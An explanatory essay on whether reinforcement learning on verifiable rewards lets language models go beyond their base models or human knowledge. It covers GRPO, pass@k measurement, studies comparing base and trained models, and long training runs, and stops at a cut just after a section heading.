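# Whether reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards moves language models beyond human knowledge

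## What would count as going beyond human knowledge

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a question, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training raises the probability of the answers marked right. AI companies have relied on RLVR since 2024 to improve their models at mathematics and programming.

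A language model first learns from text written almost entirely by people. In RLVR, a program rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble anything a person has written, so the training could in principle take a model beyond its human examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of that name, gave this as a motive for the method. It argued that human demonstrations limit a model to their own level and close off "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways".

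Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards has moved language models beyond human knowledge. Some have compared models before and after the training, and many of their results suggest that it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Others point to new mathematics that AI systems have produced since 2023. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but much of it comes from the word "beyond", which people use in at least three senses. Telling these senses apart requires some knowledge of what a single training step does and how researchers count successes.

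### From pretraining to a checked answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the weights, the many numbers inside the model, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a very large collection of text. To get an answer, a program samples from the model by drawing a token at random according to the computed probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating until the answer is complete. Because each draw is random, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. It is therefore more accurate to give the model's success rate on a problem, which might be 0.9 or 0.001, than to say whether it "can" solve it.

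RLVR shifts these success rates. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which described the training of a family of open models. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models often scored answers with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verifier, a function that checks the answer. A verifier may compare a final number with the known one or run code against a set of tests.

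One widely used update rule is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the program samples a group of answers, and the verifier gives answer i a reward r_i, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The program then computes an advantage for each answer:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes each token of an answer more probable if the answer's reward is above the group mean (a positive advantage) and less probable if it is below (a negative advantage). If one answer in a group of eight is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are right, each right answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. A right answer therefore has a much larger effect on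 the update when right answers are rare, provided that the group contains at least one.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, sampling 16 answers to each question. During this training, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

GRPO also uses clipping to limit how far one update can move the model. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, commonly 20%. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that a token at probability 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 has effectively no ceiling. An unfamiliar line of reasoning is likely to need unlikely tokens. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28%, which helps a little by letting the token at 0.01 rise to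 0.0128.

### When every answer fails

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) writes out the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the update, as a sum in which every term is multiplied by an advantage, so the sum is zero when every advantage is zero. *POPE* (2026) describes the result as a feedback loop in which the model sharpens on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones.

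A group with eight right answers gives no signal either. *DAPO* discards both kinds of group and keeps sampling new questions until it has a full batch of questions with both right and wrong answers. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that, with a fixed group size, hard questions nearly always get rejected, and it draws more samples for them instead. The number of samples needed rises sharply as questions get harder. If a model solves a question with probability p, the expected number of samples before it has produced at least one right and one wrong answer is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1. This is about 10 at p = 0.1, the figure in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), and about 1,000 at p = 0.001.

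*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) derives another effect of filtering on very hard questions. A wrong answer to such a question usually sits in a group where every answer is wrong, so it carries no penalty. Keeping only the groups that contain both right and wrong answers therefore makes the average penalty on wrong answers many times larger. A right answer is nearly always in a mixed group already, so its average reward hardly changes. As a result, the model learns more to avoid the wrong answers it has produced than to repeat the rare right one.

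When every answer in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing from that question, but training on other questions may still raise its success rate there because the same weights serve them all. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model on a graph search task that it never solved at the start. Methods with denser rewards, incentives for diversity and finer credit assignment all failed. The model eventually solved the task when they added easier examples to the training set, without changing the algorithm. This is a single artificial task, but it is enough to refute the general claim that RLVR cannot teach a model anything it never gets right at the start.

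AlphaZero could learn Go with no human examples because every game has a winner, so even random play produces a signal. A random string of tokens almost never answers a mathematical question. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining makes success frequent enough to reward, but also confines exploration to what the base model is already likely to write. The Tsinghua study also found that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when given many attempts. In a talk on the study, Yue and colleagues put the number of possible games of Go at around 10^768 and the number of possible model outputs at around 10^10,000.

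### Counting attempts

If a model solves a problem on some attempts but not others, comparing two models requires specifying how many attempts each one gets. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written problems with one attempt per problem, and 70.2% with 100 attempts per problem.

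The crudest way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples per problem and look for a success, but the result varies a good deal from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k samples, picked from the n without replacement, are all wrong. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 56 ways to pick five wrong answers out of 252 ways to pick five answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. One might be tempted to take the observed success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − 0.8^5, which gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low. Averaging the first formula over all the problems gives the score for the whole test.

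If the base model's success rate on a single problem is 0.001, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.999^k.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | An example of that number in use |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | training group in Yue and colleagues |
| 16 | 1.6% | training group in *DeepSeek-R1* |
| 64 | 6.2% | training group in *DeepSeekMath* |
| 256 | 23% | test budget in Yue and colleagues |
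| 1,024 | 64% | largest test budget in Yue and colleagues |

A test can therefore show that the base model solves a problem even if training on that problem would rarely produce a right answer. In a group of eight, the answers will almost always be all wrong, so the model learns nothing from them. A long run helps only a little. R1-Zero went through its training questions 1.6 times on average, generating about 26 answers per question, which at this success rate would include a right answer 2.5% of the time. With the 1,024 attempts allowed in a test, the base model will more often than not produce at least one right answer, and the problem will be counted as solved.

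Suppose that RLVR, perhaps by way of easier problems, raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.001 to 0.5. A user who asks once or twice sees a new ability, while a researcher who samples 1,024 times will probably see an old ability that has become reliable. Both descriptions are correct, and they differ only because of the number of attempts. The second describes sharpening, which means moving probability towards correct answers that the model could already sample. A model's reach is the set of problems it solves at least once within a stated number of attempts. The limit is necessary because, as Yue and colleagues observe, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, so without a limit every problem would be within every model's reach.

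Failure is also weaker evidence of a model's limits than it looks. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem, we can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. Smaller samples are much weaker evidence. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) selected eight problems that neither the base model nor its RL-trained version solved in 16 attempts, but that a third setup, RL-REPLACE, solved at least once. RL-REPLACE was right in 9.4% of its attempts on these problems, but only 3.6% when given 256 attempts per problem, because the selection had favoured problems on which it had been lucky. The base model also solved two of the eight when forced to begin its answer with the word "Alright". The paper sensibly doesn't count these problems as evidence of new capability.

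With large budgets, the opposite danger is that a model gets the right answer without sound reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a success rate of exactly 0.001. By the table above, 1,024 such guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Models do not guess uniformly, but any test that checks only a final number has this problem. Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning by hand to address it. A suite of program tests is much harder to pass by luck, and a formal proof checker is harder still.

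### Three senses of "beyond"

The claim that RLVR takes models beyond what came before can mean that the trained model solves problems the base model could not solve in the same number of attempts. It can also mean that the model has produced a new result, such as a correct construction, algorithm or proof that no human had produced before. Or it can mean that the model has formed a new concept, meaning an idea absent from human writing. These claims are often discussed together, but any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

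Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment extended what a model could do without adding to human knowledge of graphs. After training, the model solved a graph search task that it had previously failed completely, but textbook algorithms already solve such tasks in a fraction of a second.

FunSearch is an example of a new result without new reach. It found mathematical constructions that no one had found before, but it used a language model that nobody retrained, so the discovery did not come from RLVR on the problem. New results can also be very easy to produce. For example, the product of two random hundred-digit numbers is almost certainly a number that no human has seen. A new result matters more when people wanted it and had looked for it without success.

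A new concept without a new result is rarer, but mathematics has examples. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane published their definition of a category in 1945, largely to make precise a notion of "natural" correspondence that mathematicians already used informally. Their contribution was the concept more than any theorem that came with it. A base model, which has had no reinforcement learning, could in principle also produce a new concept by writing down a useful definition that no one had thought of, even if it proved nothing with it.

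The last sense is the hardest to establish. A verifier does not measure it, since a proof checker accepts a valid proof whether it rests on a startling new idea or on tedious case analysis. Experts can support the claim that an idea is absent from human writing by searching the literature, but they can never quite prove it. Novelty is also a matter of degree. Most human ideas combine earlier ones, and mathematicians can reasonably disagree about when a combination counts as a new idea.

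### Why the two bodies of evidence do not meet

Studies of pass@k score hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem, so they need an automatic verifier. In mathematics, this normally means comparing the model's answer with a stored one. *DAPO* computes its reward this way, using a training set of 17,000 questions with integer answers. A model may learn to solve more problems of this kind, but it cannot find an answer that people lack. The solutions may also have been in the pretraining text, so a base model that succeeds after many attempts may be relying partly on memory. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand for this reason, after noticing more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from a single programming contest site.

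Discovery systems have the reverse problem. They work on questions with no stored answer, and their results are plainly new to people. But their reports do not compare the trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning, given the same problem and compute budget. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether the training made the discovery possible, reduced the compute it required, or made no difference.

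Even a single such run would be weak evidence. Suppose the trained model finds a proof once in a hundred attempts and the earlier model fails in all hundred of its own. If the two models had the same success rate, a lone success would still come from the trained model half the time. Ten successes against none would be much stronger evidence, since all ten would come from the trained model by chance less than once in a thousand times. But a discovery is usually a single success after a long and expensive search, and few people repeat the search to make the same discovery ten times.

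### Four questions and four sources

Four questions help to establish what a given discovery implies about RLVR.

1. Did the system involve reinforcement learning on checkable rewards?
2. Was the result new to humans?
3. Would the model before that training have found it on the same budget?
4. Is the idea itself new, or a new combination of known ones?

The third question bears most directly on the training, but for the reasons above it is also the one that most often lacks an answer. When it does, the best alternative is to ask which of the trained weights, the search, the verifier and human direction could have produced the result.

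The Codex experiments show how much the first three can matter separately. A version of the model that OpenAI had further tuned on correct, standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. The weights account for most of that, since GPT-3, which lacked the training on code, solved none. Chen and colleagues then drew a hundred attempts per problem. Choosing among these by the model's own probabilities raised the share of problems solved to 44.5%, while choosing with the unit tests raised it to 77.5%. Both figures come from the same weights and the same amount of search, so the 33-point gap is due entirely to the verifier. A discovery system that runs millions of attempts through a reliable scoring program may depend even more on its verifier.

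Human direction is harder to quantify. People choose the problem, write the verifier, decide which known results to supply, and pick out the outputs worth publishing. These choices can decide the outcome even when the people making them contribute nothing to the solution. In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment, the algorithm stayed the same, and the model scored above zero because the researchers gave it easier problems to practise on.

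## The finding that base models catch up when given many attempts

*DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning made its model right more often on a typical attempt but barely changed the share of problems that the model solved at least once in many attempts. The comparison covered one model, already tuned to follow instructions, and two sets of mathematics problems. Yue and colleagues repeated it on several families of models and found much the same pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images.

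### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (weights), and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. The SimpleRLZoo project had already trained a version of each with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models with high AIME scores. The base and trained versions received the same prompts, without the worked examples that researchers usually show a base model to keep its output in order, a choice that if anything favoured the trained models.

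Both versions were sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and this top-p setting removes the rarest tokens, which together hold the last 5% of the probability. The base model in these tests therefore already favored likely tokens a little more than the raw model does. Yue and colleagues chose 0.6 because both versions did well at that temperature, while the base model became incoherent at temperatures above 1.

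With one attempt per problem, the trained models were ahead, but the base models gained more from each extra attempt and overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but lost that lead with more attempts. The same pattern appeared in the programming and image tests, where the starting models had already had some tuning.

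To see how the gap develops, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and held back 821 others for testing. The scores below are percentages from their GRPO run.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
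| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the drop in pass@256 comes after training has stopped helping much on new problems. In the first 150 steps, single-attempt accuracy on the held-out problems rises by 15 points while pass@256 falls by less than one. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rises by only 3 points and pass@256 falls by more than 4, or about 36 of the 821 problems. Accuracy on the training problems meanwhile keeps rising, from 26.1% to 42.5%, which looks like ordinary overfitting.

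Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently surpass the trained ones when given many attempts. But in their tests of other algorithms, models trained with three of the six scored 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model at 256 attempts on the held-out problems. On MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, all six trained models scored above it. A safer claim is that base models catch up and often take a small lead.

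In the same runs, Yue and colleagues measured how far each trained model's pass@1 fell below the base model's pass@256, which they treated as a ceiling. The gap was more than 40 points for all six algorithms on the held-out Omni-MATH problems, and a little over 20 on the easier MATH500. So training had made the models reliable on only some of the problems the base model could solve within 256 attempts, and the choice of algorithm mattered little.

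### Problems gained and problems lost

Two models with equal scores may solve different problems, so we can't tell from scores alone whether training added anything. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench programming problems, a starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20. Both solved the same 19, so the trained version solved only one problem that the starting model hadn't, and missed four that it had.

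In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of count on a much larger scale, allowing up to 8,192 attempts on each mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some logic puzzles. For each pair of models, they sorted the problems by whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither ever solved them. In most pairs, the starting model was distilled, meaning it had learned to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. One of the trained models, ProRL, came from an unusually long training run. Four of the seven people who wrote the paper had also worked on ProRL, so they were unlikely to be hostile to it.

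| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Some of these gains and losses must be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 8,000 attempts may well succeed in one test run and fail in the next, so even a model compared with itself would appear to gain some problems and lose others. But luck alone would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so it cannot explain 175 losses against 48 gains, though it could easily explain 23 against 16.

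Gains made up at most 2% of the problems the trained models solved, except for OLMo-2-1B, where they made up 10%. They were rarest in mathematics. Wu and colleagues found the clearest ones in puzzles such as colouring a graph or transforming a row of cells, and they offer two explanations. In some puzzles, the starting model could already do each part of the task but seldom combined them. In others, it could partly do the task but failed to write its answers in the required format. Few people would call learning a format a new ability to reason, even though it raises the score.

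Wu and colleagues also followed one 1.5B model through 300 steps of DAPO training. Its pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 86.5% in the first 120 steps and then to 79.7%. As in the Omni-MATH run, most of the drop came late in training.

The trained models also give a narrower range of answers. On AIME 2024, DAPO-32B was right in 51% of its attempts, compared with 18% for its base model, and the entropy of its final answers (a measure of how widely they vary) fell by about half. Its individual tokens became more varied, which suggests that it reasoned in more varied ways but reached fewer different answers. An AIME problem has only one right answer, so any model that is right more often will give fewer different answers. Wu and colleagues interpret the narrower range as a loss of exploration, but the counts of lost problems are better evidence that training has a drawback.

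### Why sharpening is the expected result

A standard piece of theory predicts much of this. Suppose that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model, base model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the base model's, and β sets the price of moving. Write q(y) for the base model's probability of giving answer y, and r(y) for the reward of that answer. The best possible trained model then gives each answer the probability

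π(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For any distribution p, some rearranging turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(p, π). The first term does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at p = π.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). If β is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A success rate of 0.001 rises to about 0.96, and one of 0.00001 rises to 0.18. But a success rate of 10^−9 rises only to about 0.00002, so 1,024 attempts would produce a right answer only about 2% of the time. An ideal learner of this kind would reliably solve problems that the base model solves occasionally, but would still rarely solve those that were nearly impossible for the base model.

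The formula does not explain why the curves cross. It predicts that training raises the success rate on every problem, so the trained model should lead at every k. The losses must come from differences between real training and the ideal. Suppose a problem has two valid approaches, and only the more common one appears among the eight sampled answers. The update then favours that approach, and the model may later fail on a different problem where only the rarer one works. Yue and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the trained model had simply become less random. They raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the trained model still trailed the base model at large k.

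Most of these models are held back by a lack of right answers to reward, not by the KL penalty. At a success rate of 10^−9, a right answer turns up about once in a billion attempts. The Omni-MATH runs had no KL penalty. When Yue and colleagues added one with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 dropped well below that of the run without it, even though the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point. With β that small, the factor exp(1/β) is about 10^434, enough to raise a success rate of 10^−9 almost to 1.

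That obstacle is practical, not logical. A language model answers every problem with the same weights, so training on one problem can change its success rate on others. The formula doesn't account for this. Imagine a problem that takes five steps, each of which the model gets right 2% of the time. If the steps are independent, its success rate is 0.02^5, or about 3 in a billion, and the model would learn nothing from any feasible number of attempts at that problem. Now suppose the model trains on easier problems that exercise the steps one at a time, and its success rate on each step rises to 90%. Its success rate on the hard problem becomes 0.9^5, or 59%, before it has received any reward on that problem.

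Real problems do not divide as neatly as they do in the theory, but Prakash and Buvanesh saw something similar when training on easier examples enabled a model to succeed at graph search, where it had always failed. The puzzles on which Wu and colleagues found gains also fit, because the starting model already had the component skills. Weight sharing can also do harm, because an update that helps on one problem may lower the success rate on another. Whether training expands the range of problems a model can solve therefore depends on the training problems and the length of training, and it has to be tested by experiment because the theory does not settle it.

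### Solutions the base model could have written

Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim than that base models solve the same problems. They argue that the trained model's reasoning already exists among the things the base model might write. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a response of T tokens it is

exp(−(1/T) × sum of the log probabilities of the tokens)

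so a perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. They took two AIME problems and sampled 16 responses to each from both the base model and the trained one. The base model found the trained model's responses about as predictable as the more predictable of its own.

Low perplexity is weaker evidence than it may seem, partly because it was measured on only two problems. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens, and most tokens in a solution are routine. Suppose that a 1,000-token solution depends on a single step to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. That step raises the perplexity of the whole text by less than 1%, yet it makes the solution 10,000 times harder to sample. Low perplexity therefore shows that the trained model's writing is typical of the base model, but not that the base model would have found the decisive step.

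*Reasoning with Sampling* (Aayush Karan and Yilun Du, October 2025) tests more directly how much better a base model can do without training. The method samples whole answers in proportion to the base model's probability q raised to a power, usually 4. This makes likely answers much more common without a verifier or any change to the weights. It is the KL formula again with the model's log probability in place of the reward, since q^4 equals q × exp(3 log q).

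Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it works one token at a time. Suppose the first token is either A, which has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely answers, or B, which has probability 0.4 and leads to only one. Raising the token probabilities to the fourth power makes the model choose A 84% of the time. But each answer after A has a probability of only 0.06, against 0.4 for the answer after B, so raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power selects the answer after B more than 99% of the time. Nobody can compute these probabilities for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and accepts or rejects the change according to how likely the new version is.

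On MATH500, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from about 50% to 75%, while a version trained with GRPO on MATH problems reached about 79%. On the hand-written programming problems that Chen and colleagues had used for Codex, the untrained model scored slightly higher than the trained one. The method also avoided the usual loss of variety over many attempts. Replacing training this way takes several times as much computation per answer, but the results show that the original weights could already produce most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy on these tests. The method should do worst on problems where a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, because sharpening then makes the right answer even rarer. A verifier can correct such a model if the right answer appears at all.

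Distillation gives the opposite result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models built from it, one by reinforcement learning (Oat-Zero) and one by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model stayed well above the base model at every number of attempts. The teacher's solutions contain steps that the student would almost never have produced on its own, and imitation raises the probability of those steps without the student having to generate them first.

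The teacher was a much larger model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the student's new reasoning came from the teacher's pretraining or from the teacher's RLVR. The comparison does show that a 7B model can learn more than its own RLVR run taught it, so size alone does not explain Oat-Zero's limits.

Wu and colleagues ran a tighter comparison, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problem set with each method. Supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions, gained 49 OlympiadBench problems and lost 25 at 256 attempts, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61. On Minerva, supervised training gained 28 and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training objective causes the narrowing. That goes a little far, because supervised training also gave the model text it had not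 written, and this extra material could explain the difference equally well.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The most serious objection to these comparisons is that a model may reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls pass@k "a flawed measure of reasoning" for this reason. If base models guess more than trained ones, they will seem to catch up in reasoning when they have not.

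One example is an AIME question about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B's response stated falsely that the rhombus must be a square, put its centre in the wrong place, and arrived at the correct answer, 480. Another response, about a tetrahedron, set up the wrong equations, stated that the values had been worked out without showing any calculation, and gave the correct answer, 104. That answer could be a lucky guess or a memory of the published solution.

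Wen and colleagues therefore count an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) are correct. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, applies the usual pass@k formula to this stricter count. They had hundreds of thousands of solutions, too many to read by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to grade each one three times. They reported results under three rules, which required at least one, a majority, or all of the three grades to be favourable, and they checked some of the hard cases by hand.

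They applied this to DAPO-32B and its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data cutoff, so the base model could not have memorised the answers.

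Results on the other three mathematics benchmarks supported the objection less. On MATH500 and AMC23, another set of contest problems, the base model could find sound solutions given enough attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's physics questions and free-form answers, since the model's DAPO training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The version of the paper that Wen and colleagues (2026) published a year later also compares a distilled 7B model with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, the model that RLVR produced from it. The two had no distinct gap at large K on either AIME benchmark, even by the stricter measure.

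Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers alone might improve reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 5% of the time, and that a fifth of the model's attempts use sound reasoning. Under GRPO, a sound attempt then has an average advantage of about +1.6 and a flawed one about −0.4. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the verifier checks only the final answer. This holds whenever sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning, but the argument covers only the problems in the training set and does not guarantee improvement on others.

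The incentive for sound reasoning also runs out once the model gives almost no wrong answers to compare against. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time after 400 steps. On the typical question, about 30% of those correct answers still contained flawed reasoning, which the training could no longer remove.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the concern that models might guess correct answers, and their manual checks seem to count against guessing as the main explanation. They read every solution with a correct answer to the GSM8K problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. The trained model also had 25, and 23 of them had at least one. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could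 sometimes answer without any reasoning. This left the base model with seven rarely solved problems. They set one aside as ambiguous and found sound reasoning for 5 of the other 6. The trained model had sound reasoning for 4 of 6.

These checks are conclusive only for GSM8K, whose problems are easy enough that a base model should produce a sound solution in at least one of its attempts. With 5 successes out of 6, the true share on AIME could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The model was also smaller than the one Wen and colleagues tested, and the filter had removed the problems on which guessing works best. So the two AIME results do not really contradict each other.

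The automatic judge may fail a terse but valid solution where it would pass a longer one, because its instructions tell it to look for missing steps as well as mistakes. Wu and colleagues measured an average AIME 2024 response of about 1,250 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B and 6,900 for DAPO-32B, and the case that Yue and colleagues set aside as ambiguous was a solution that skipped steps. Some of the gap could therefore reflect how much the models write down. That is unlikely to explain all of it, since errors like the false square are real and the lead on AIME 2025 persisted under all three rules for combining verdicts.

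Programming problems avoid the need for a judge, because guesses rarely pass a good set of tests, but studies of them disagree. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up. Wen and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts and found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, and that Skywork-OR1-7B did so on version 6. Wu and colleagues tested the same two trained models on version 6 with 2,048 attempts. Of 131 problems, the starting model solved 84, AceReason 83 and Skywork 82. The starting model may need more than 1,024 attempts to catch up, but differences of one or two problems are too small to settle the disagreement.

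After these corrections, the claim that RLVR reduces the range of problems a model can solve looks doubtful for AIME, where pass@k counts base models' correct guesses as successes. The claim that RLVR mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve is better supported. Even by the stricter measure, it fits the results on MATH500, AMC23 and Minerva, and those of the distilled 7B model on AIME. It also fits Wu and colleagues' counts, in which models gained few problems after RLVR. The best evidence here that RLVR lets a model solve new mathematics problems is DAPO-32B's lead on AIME 2025, but that result comes from one pair of models and 30 problems.

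Wen and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-32B performed nearly as well as DAPO-32B after it was trained to imitate DAPO-32B's solutions. They take this as a sign that RLVR had produced reasoning that the base model could not sample on its own. The result shows that the solutions are useful training data, but training on a base model's rarest good solutions could have a similar effect.

### Small models and short runs

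The models in these experiments have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and most of the training runs were short. Yue and colleagues' own mathematics runs lasted at most 450 steps, and the programming model they tested had trained for 832. When they increased the number of answers per question from 8 to 32, they could run only 220 steps. Pass@128 improved, but the base model still overtook the trained one when given enough attempts. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, which took more than two weeks on 32 processors, and reached about 44% on AIME 2024, short of the 50% in the original report.

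AI companies train much larger models, and most do not release the versions from before reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot make the comparison. DeepSeek did publish both R1-Zero and its base model, but the base model has 671 billion parameters, which makes thousands of attempts per problem very expensive.

The effect of greater scale is hard to predict. A larger base model already solves more problems, which gives training more to sharpen but leaves fewer problems to gain. It may also occasionally solve problems that a small model never does, giving training something to reward. In Wu and colleagues' counts, the 14B models gained fewer problems than the 7B models, but these models also differed in their training and did not all take the same tests. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually let a model surpass its base. They suggest that this may require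 better exploration and perhaps a different kind of task, since in their experiments the model wrote one answer and received one mark, with no chance to use feedback and try again.

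## Experiments in which training reached new problems

Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training might take a model beyond its base model's abilities. In May 2025, a month after their study appeared, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA published *ProRL*, which tested this. They trained a 1.5B-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, while Yue and colleagues' mathematics runs had stopped by step 450. They also used a wider mix of about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. DeepSeek had already trained the starting model to imitate R1's solutions, so it was not a raw base model.

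Long runs tend to stall, partly because the KL penalty grows as the model moves away from its fixed reference model, cancelling more of any reward it could still gain. When progress stopped, Liu and colleagues replaced the reference with a recent copy of the trained model and continued training. In the ideal theory described earlier, each stage multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β), so two stages multiply them by exp(2/β), as if β were half as large. With β at 0.1, a success rate of one in a billion would rise to about 0.00002 after one stage and to about one in three after two. This assumes that training finds right answers to reward, which a reset does not guarantee.

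On some tasks, the starting model failed at every number of attempts that Liu and colleagues tried, while the trained model reached a pass rate of 100%. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that ProRL's gains came on two-dimensional letter puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a library of automatically generated problems. On several mathematics benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy rose, but pass@k at large k stayed level or fell. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had performed worst.

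Wu and colleagues counted far more losses than gains for the second version of the model, which is consistent with these mixed results. Some of the puzzle gains they found came from learning the answer format, so a model that fails a puzzle at every k may be closer to solving it than its score of zero suggests.

### Problems that defeat small open models

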